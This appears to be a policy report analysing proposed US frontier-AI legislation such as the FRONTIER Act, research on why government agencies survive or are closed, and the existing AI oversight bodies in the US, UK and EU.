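| Warner, Schatz and Kim, September 2026 | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Binding standards, and access 45 days before release |
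| Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford, September 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Enforcement of disclosure rules |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to a licence. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* welcomed the bill as a serious attempt at accountability. The department is suited to dangerous tests because it runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets. But it has also long developed technology, work it partly inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission, so the bill would not entirely avoid that commission's conflict between promotion and safety. The programme would end after seven years.

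Senator Warner's July bill would have required companies to hand over a model's weights and the software needed to run it. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill did not make a model's release depend on finishing the tests. The bill also had no procedure for disputes over results. Warner's September bill with Schatz and Kim, which Belmore calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would have more than doubled the access period and added binding standards. Even 45 days of access would help only if officials could find a problem in that time and act on it.

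The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a narrower measure, which would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models and let the Homeland Security Department order them to do it. Stanciuc's *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (2026) reports that Senator Kennedy planned a similar requirement for shutdown mechanisms. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) describes a transparency bill from two Democrats and two Republicans that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Using an existing agency saves time, but the commission mostly deals with deception and competition and has little experience of testing technology. Stan reported that the separate draft from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would have let a company challenge a blocked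 release in federal court.

Further proposals followed the election. On 19 November, Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline can attract supporters who would disagree over the wording of a bill, so the bargaining that Moe described probably still lies ahead.

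### Inside the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt at a complete regulatory system. Trahan released a revised version in November, but the terms below are from the version she and Obernolte introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase as developers grow.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
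|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Keep a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time |

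The bill's strongest power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a weapon, an unsupervised attack or a loss of control. A verifier who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and prosecution if they did it wilfully.

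These limits are sensible to someone worried about government overreach, but to someone worried about AI they put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the government would need to show that a catastrophe was imminent while the company held most of the evidence. Federal officials could also restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this section, so it might take away emergency powers that a president could try to use now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes a similar complaint about the draft Anthropic circulated in October, which he considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

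The office itself is weakly established. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the Under Secretary exists because of one line in the definitions. The Commerce Secretary would fill the post, and the sponsors' summary lists no budget, staff or term of office. A Secretary who disliked the law could appoint someone who disliked it too.

The deadlines in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are better designed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. Large developers would have a year from the law's passage to publish their frameworks, and that date doesn't appear to move if officials are late. The arrangement for verifiers is more fragile, because a company can't hire a licensed verifier until the Under Secretary has written the licensing rules and approved one. Delay would leave the largest developers without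 a verifier.

Besides the US attorney general, state attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. State enforcement is probably the bill's best protection against a hostile administration, since the other party will nearly always control some states. The summary gives ordinary citizens no right to seek penalties. It also lacks the June draft's protection for employees who report violations, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that employees could still report incidents through the confidential channel, but could then lose their jobs.

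In return for federal rules, states would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports at frontier developers. The sponsors want to displace laws including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States would keep laws that protect children and laws on how people use AI. The June draft would have displaced more state law, and for that reason *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it harmful overall, though the best federal framework yet proposed. Even under the narrower version, if the new office did nothing, a state could enforce the existing federal rules but could not write the missing ones. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, most states could set stricter limits on factories, so they could still act when the federal agency was weak.

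### The case against a strong design now

People who think a powerful AI regulator is premature can point to the clauses that Congress has found hardest to write. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a company had reached an "acceptable" level of safety, defined as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to kill a million people, the expected loss would be 100 lives. A verifier would have to guess how many lives the model might save, for example through better medicines, and a modest change in the estimate of either the risk or the lives saved could reverse the answer. Courts demanded careful balancing over asbestos, which had decades of evidence, and would be unlikely to ask for less here.

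Definitions are hard to settle even when the subject is familiar. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress required companies to report critical cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents count. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, foreign and industry rules for frontier AI, finds that governments agree on the broad approach but disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

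Expertise is the next difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology observes of OpenAI's proposal that a mandatory check before release binds companies only as far as the office has the people and tools to finish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private verifiers from the start. Either way, the checkers would compete with AI companies, which pay more, for the same small group of specialists.

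Early rules may also target the wrong thing, as OSHA's did. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and the law would no longer cover its developer. The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to consider such advances when reviewing the threshold, but allows only increases. A July bill published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) defines a frontier model by whether it performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. That definition would stay useful longer, but a company could not be sure whether the law covered its model until someone had tested it.

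Supporters of regulation can fix several of these faults without giving up on an agency, for example by letting officials lower the threshold as well as raise it. They would also say that officials can develop expertise only once an agency exists, as the FDA's inspectors did under a weak law. The sharper dispute is over how long an early law should last. Hawley and Blumenthal's seven-year limit would force Congress to correct its mistakes, and it suits people who fear a permanent error. But if their bill passed in 2027, its supporters would need a new majority, and probably a president's signature, to renew it in 2034.

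## Why some agencies survive and others are closed or weakened

Few agencies have an expiry date like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but the political scientist David Lewis found that more than half of the agencies the US government set up after the Second World War had gone by the end of 1997. Others stay open but are hollowed out, meaning that politicians take away their staff, money, powers or will to act.

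### How often agencies close

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that 251 of 426 US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 had closed, or 59 per cent. He compiled the list from the *United States Government Manual*, which has an appendix of defunct bodies, and left out advisory committees, research institutions and bodies shared with other countries. His abstract gives the share as 62 per cent, which doesn't match his count. The figure to use is 59 per cent, because Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, also arrives at it, with 250 closures among 423 agencies.

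In the 1970s Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had closed. But he studied agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed every one that opened and closed between those years.

Lewis counts an agency as closed if the government abolished it outright, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Another office usually took over a closed agency's work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Transportation Department. Four narcotics agencies count as closed because the government replaced them with the Drug Enforcement Administration, which people who wanted stronger enforcement preferred. The 59 per cent figure therefore overstates how often opponents managed to end a policy.

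Lewis then estimated what raised the risk of closure. He used a Cox model, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the risk that an agency closes at age t, given that it has lasted until then, and h₀(t) is the underlying risk at that age. Each x is a circumstance, such as having a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began, and each b measures how much that circumstance matters. For that example b was 0.52, so the risk was about two-thirds higher (exp(0.52) ≈ 1.68). The model can also include agencies that were still open in 1997, even though their full lifespans were unknown.

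Roughly 4 per cent of the agencies closed in an average year. At that rate, an agency has a 72 per cent chance of lasting eight years, or two presidential terms. If the yearly risk rises by two-thirds, the chance falls to 58 per cent.

The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. A hostile House majority made little difference by itself. But the risk more than tripled when one party had founded the agency while controlling the whole government and the other party then took full control. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action.

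From January 2027 a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress, and judging by history, existing agencies are fairly safe under divided government. A regulator founded in 2027 would be in danger from January 2029 if its opponents won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

### Designs that lasted

In his 2004 article, Lewis asked whether insulation from presidential control helped agencies last. He estimated each feature's effect while holding the others constant.

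| Feature | Chance of lasting 50 years with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates an industry or activity | About 48% | About 25% |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | Close to 60% | 20% |
| Leaders with fixed terms | About 35% | 25% |
| Founded by statute | 20 to 30 points higher | – |
| Rule limiting how many leaders one party can have | More than twice as likely | – |

Multi-member commissions were less likely to survive than agencies with a single head, unless they had fixed terms and a party-balance rule. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission weakened fixed terms, but fixed terms had one of the smaller effects on survival.

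Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because presidents differ sharply from one another while the political center of Congress shifts slowly. An agency that a new president can't redirect stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. Another possible explanation is that politicians insulate the agencies they care about most, which they would have defended anyway. Lewis tried to rule this out by accounting for the politics when each agency began, but his controls are crude.

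Insulating an agency from political control has drawbacks. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways, to keep transport from becoming a "political football". As president, he complained that federal transport policy was fragmented, and he supported a single department. An agency that the president can't direct may also go on making mistakes that voters elected him to stop.

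### The dangerous early years

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, propose that an agency's risk of being closed rises at first and then falls, whereas scholars used to think it was highest when the agency was new and fell steadily. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from its failures, which are rare, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so they usually wait for some bad news before acting. If years pass without any, they come to trust the agency.

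The same post-war data supported them. The risk started low, peaked when agencies were about two to five years old, and then fell. The estimates allowed for changes of party, so the peak doesn't simply reflect the arrival of a new government.

They also found that agencies were safer when the government had a large deficit, although politicians nearly always say a closure will save money. Severance pay, relocation and deals with the agency's defenders cost money immediately, and the agency's duties usually continue elsewhere. When Republicans proposed abolishing the Energy Department in the 1990s, its secretary cited a study estimating that an earlier plan would have saved $3.5 million, mostly from the secretary's office.

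A regulator founded in 2027 would be two years old at the next change of president, just as the risk reached its peak.

### Britain

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British public bodies from 1985 to 2008, of which 420 closed. Regulators' yearly risk of closure was about half that of bodies representing groups such as consumers. A British government with a majority can abolish almost any body it likes, but the difference in politics between the current government and the one that founded a body had no detectable effect on the body's risk of closure.

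Their explanation for the regulators is that closing one breaks a government's promise to investors, who will then trust its next promise less. They suggest several reasons why political distance didn't matter, including that parties may avoid closing each other's agencies for fear of retaliation. But Britain changed its governing party only once in those years, in 1997, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when power changes hands often.

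*The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) examines executive agencies, the offices that carry out ministers' policies, for example by issuing driving licences. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially ones that attracted a lot of press attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies with more income of their own were somewhat less likely to be closed.

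The two studies are compatible because Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies. Ministers lose little credibility by reorganising an office that delivers a service, but more by abolishing a regulator.

The data on closures count Britain's Food Standards Agency as a survivor, although it lost some of its responsibilities. The government set it up in 2000, after scares over salmonella and mad cow disease. In 2010 a new coalition considered abolishing it, then kept it open but took away its work on labelling and on whether food was what it was sold as. In 2013 inspectors found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

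No single factor or set of factors has explained agency survival well, according to van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018). Their study of 142 independent American agencies, *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, found that crowding was one influence, because agencies compete for limited money and political support. They also point out that there is little evidence that agencies live longer by adapting.

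### Protection that the law can't supply

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and a later history of the Food and Drug Administration, Daniel Carpenter argued that agencies gain freedom to act from their reputations. After thalidomide, doctors and the public credited the FDA with keeping a dangerous drug off the market. Companies that resented its decisions had reason to hesitate before attacking it, and politicians had to consider who would be blamed for the next bad drug.

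An agency's reputation takes years to build. Greasley and Hanretty argue that merging or renaming an agency destroys much of that reputation, because outsiders have to decide again whether to trust the new body.

Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule can also become its defenders. The political scientist Eric Patashnik argued in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when they lead people to make investments that depend on them. Congress removed many special breaks from the tax code in 1986, but few people had made investments that depended on the simpler code, and later Congresses put breaks back. By contrast, many electricity companies had fought limits on mercury from power stations, but by 2018 they had spent more than $18 billion on meeting them, and their trade association asked the Trump administration to keep the limits. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency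 withdrew the legal justification for the limits but left them in place.

Beneficiaries can defend an agency if they know they are benefiting and have some way to act together. Pensioners do this well, but people generally don't notice when a bank hasn't cheated them or a medicine hasn't poisoned them. An AI regulator would have the same problem, since its main beneficiaries would be people who were spared harm. Its most likely organised defenders are the independent evaluators and auditors whose work a law would make compulsory. Their support would help protect the regulator, but depending on people it licenses would also put it at risk of capture.

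### An office that Congress stopped paying for

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. A board divided equally between the parties and the two chambers supervised the office, and its staff produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. By the early 1990s it cost a little over $20 million a year.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show they would cut Congress's own budget first. Democratic majorities had overlooked the Office of Technology Assessment's expansion into subjects such as health care, but Carpenter and Lewis write that many Republicans resented it. Some members also complained that the office's reports took too long to help with a vote. Amo Houghton, a Republican, led an attempt to save the office, but Congress provided only enough money to shut it down, and the staff left in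 September 1995.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists on paper, and reviving it would take only an appropriation, which Senator Van Hollen proposed in November. Its exemption from White House budget review, one of the strongest protections in Lewis's table, shielded it from presidents but not from its opponents in Congress.

The office had expert readers around the world but no constituency in any member's district. An advisory body on AI would be in much the same position.

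### A bureau under attack since birth

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, had the opposite design. After the 2008 financial crisis, its founders gave it a single director whom the president could dismiss only for cause. They also let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, so Congress couldn't cut its funding through the yearly budget.

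In 2011, before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a director, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any nominee until Congress weakened the bureau. The Supreme Court struck down the director's job protection in 2020 but let the bureau continue, and in 2024 it upheld the bureau's funding by seven votes to two. Much as Patashnik would have predicted, trade groups for mortgage lenders, home builders and estate agents filed a brief in the 2024 case, supporting neither side, that warned the justices that voiding the bureau's existing rules would disrupt the housing market.

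Neither legal protection guarded against a person in charge who did not want the bureau to work. In January 2018 its acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter. In February 2025 another acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop almost all work, and in April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees. The bureau dropped many of its cases, including one against Capital One, the company that had paid the bureau's first penalty. That summer Congress cut the bureau's funding cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent of a Federal Reserve budget figure.

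The union representing employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued and stopped most of the dismissals there, arguing that officials can't refuse to carry out duties that a statute requires. An appeals panel sided with the administration, but in December 2025 the full court agreed to rehear the case. The administration also argued that the Federal Reserve had no money it could lawfully give the bureau. A judge rejected that argument, and in January 2026 Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, asked the Federal Reserve for $145 million.

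So the bureau began 2026 with its founding law intact, a reduced income, and a head who wanted to close it. The Congress that meets in January 2027 is unlikely to repeal that law, but it can't make a director bring cases. Some states have taken on part of the enforcement. New York sued Capital One in May 2025 over much the same conduct, and the FRONTIER Act would let states step in on AI in a similar way.

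### From rules to recalls

Congress created the federal auto safety agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and the hearings that followed. Its first officials quickly required seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe the agency's later history in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990).

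The agency wanted carmakers to install equipment, such as airbags, that would protect people who didn't buckle up. In 1972 a court sent the agency's rule back because it didn't specify the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Officials then allowed a device that stopped a car from starting until the front seat belts were fastened. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring it. Four years later another court threw out key parts of the agency's rule on lorry brakes.

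Recalls were much easier than new rules, because officials had to show only that a part kept failing, and judges usually agreed. Carmakers disliked paying for repairs, but a recall did not make them redesign their next model. Over the 1970s the agency put more of its effort into recalls and issued fewer important rules. Mashaw and Harfst thought recalls did much less for safety than rules, since most crashes have nothing to do with a defective part.

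The agency and its law had survived, but officials had drifted towards the work that judges and politicians let them do. Later rules often needed pressure from Congress, which ordered airbags in 1991 and rear-view cameras in 2008. The agency took another six years to issue the camera rule.

An AI regulator that the law allows to act only after an incident would start in roughly the position the auto agency ended up in. It would also lack that agency's main remedy, the recall, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

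### The AI bodies that already exist

Three governments have offices that examine advanced AI, and the five-part test separates them clearly.

| Part of the test | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | The AI Act, through the European Commission |
| Power to enforce | None | None | Fines and orders, since August 2026 |
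| Own staff and money | Tiny staff, about $11 million a year | More than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year | More than 100 staff inside the Commission |
| Use against resisting firms | Not possible | Not possible | Too early to say |
| Survival | Open, under its third name | Outlasted a change of party in 2024 | Untested |

#### The United States

The Biden administration's Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARI, the advocacy group behind September's letter to the Senate, welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

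The centre's stated purposes have moved somewhat away from safety. NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The last two could include testing dangerous models, but none of the five involves giving companies orders.

The centre is short of money, though the administration has not tried to defund it. In June, NIST planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while total funding for NIST's laboratories was due to fall. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center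 for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June, a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to give the centre a statutory basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

By November it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order of 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which probably explains the change. The centre's independence is a bigger concern. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which draws on the same Associated Press reporting, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

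Under Lewis's rules this body has survived, because it never moved. It survived even though executive action created it, the presidency changed party, and one party then held the whole government, all of which raise the risk of closure in his model. But Carpenter's argument suggests that it is losing trust, the asset that matters most to an office without powers. A testing body earns trust by publishing findings that companies or ministers would rather not see, because outsiders can judge its work only if they can read it.

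A statute would roughly halve the centre's risk of closure if Lewis's average applies. It would do less about the informal reporting line unless Congress also required publication and specified who gives the centre orders. Demand for federal action on AI is growing among safety groups and others. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, also wants the new Congress to set standards.

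#### Britain

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in the same month as the American one, building on a task force set up earlier that year. The British institute is far better funded, and the 2025 spending review set aside £240 million for it over several years. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it, which fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding about changes of party. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

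The institute can test a company's models only if the company consents. Late in 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and move the institute to arm's length from ministers, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. As a unit of a government department, the institute resembles the executive agencies in James and colleagues' study more than the regulators in Greasley and Hanretty's. Good work may therefore protect it less than its staff hope, and a future minister who wanted to make a mark could reorganise it without Parliament's approval.

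#### The European Union

Only the European Union has an office with real power over frontier developers. The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024, and the AI Act became law that summer. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents.

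The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

The AI Office's weakness is that these powers belong to the Commission, so political appointees who have to consider trade and industrial policy would decide whether to fine a large American company. The Office is part of a Commission department that also promotes European AI. Closing the Office would be disruptive, though, because some part of the Commission would still have to carry out the Act.

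In 2026 Europe's governments and Parliament amended the AI Act before much of it had taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates for "high-risk" systems. Rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing were delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

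The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and that it made little sense to punish firms for failing to meet unfinished requirements. Digital rights groups replied that the delay left people unprotected and rewarded companies that had done nothing to prepare. Patashnik's argument gives supporters of the Act another reason to worry. Few companies have invested in complying with a duty that hasn't started, so it is easiest to postpone just before it begins, and each postponement gives firms reason to think they can safely wait again.

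The delay did not affect the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to people worried about severe risks. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply with those rules, but Meta refused. Meta can try to show that it complies another way, and officials now have the legal power to check.
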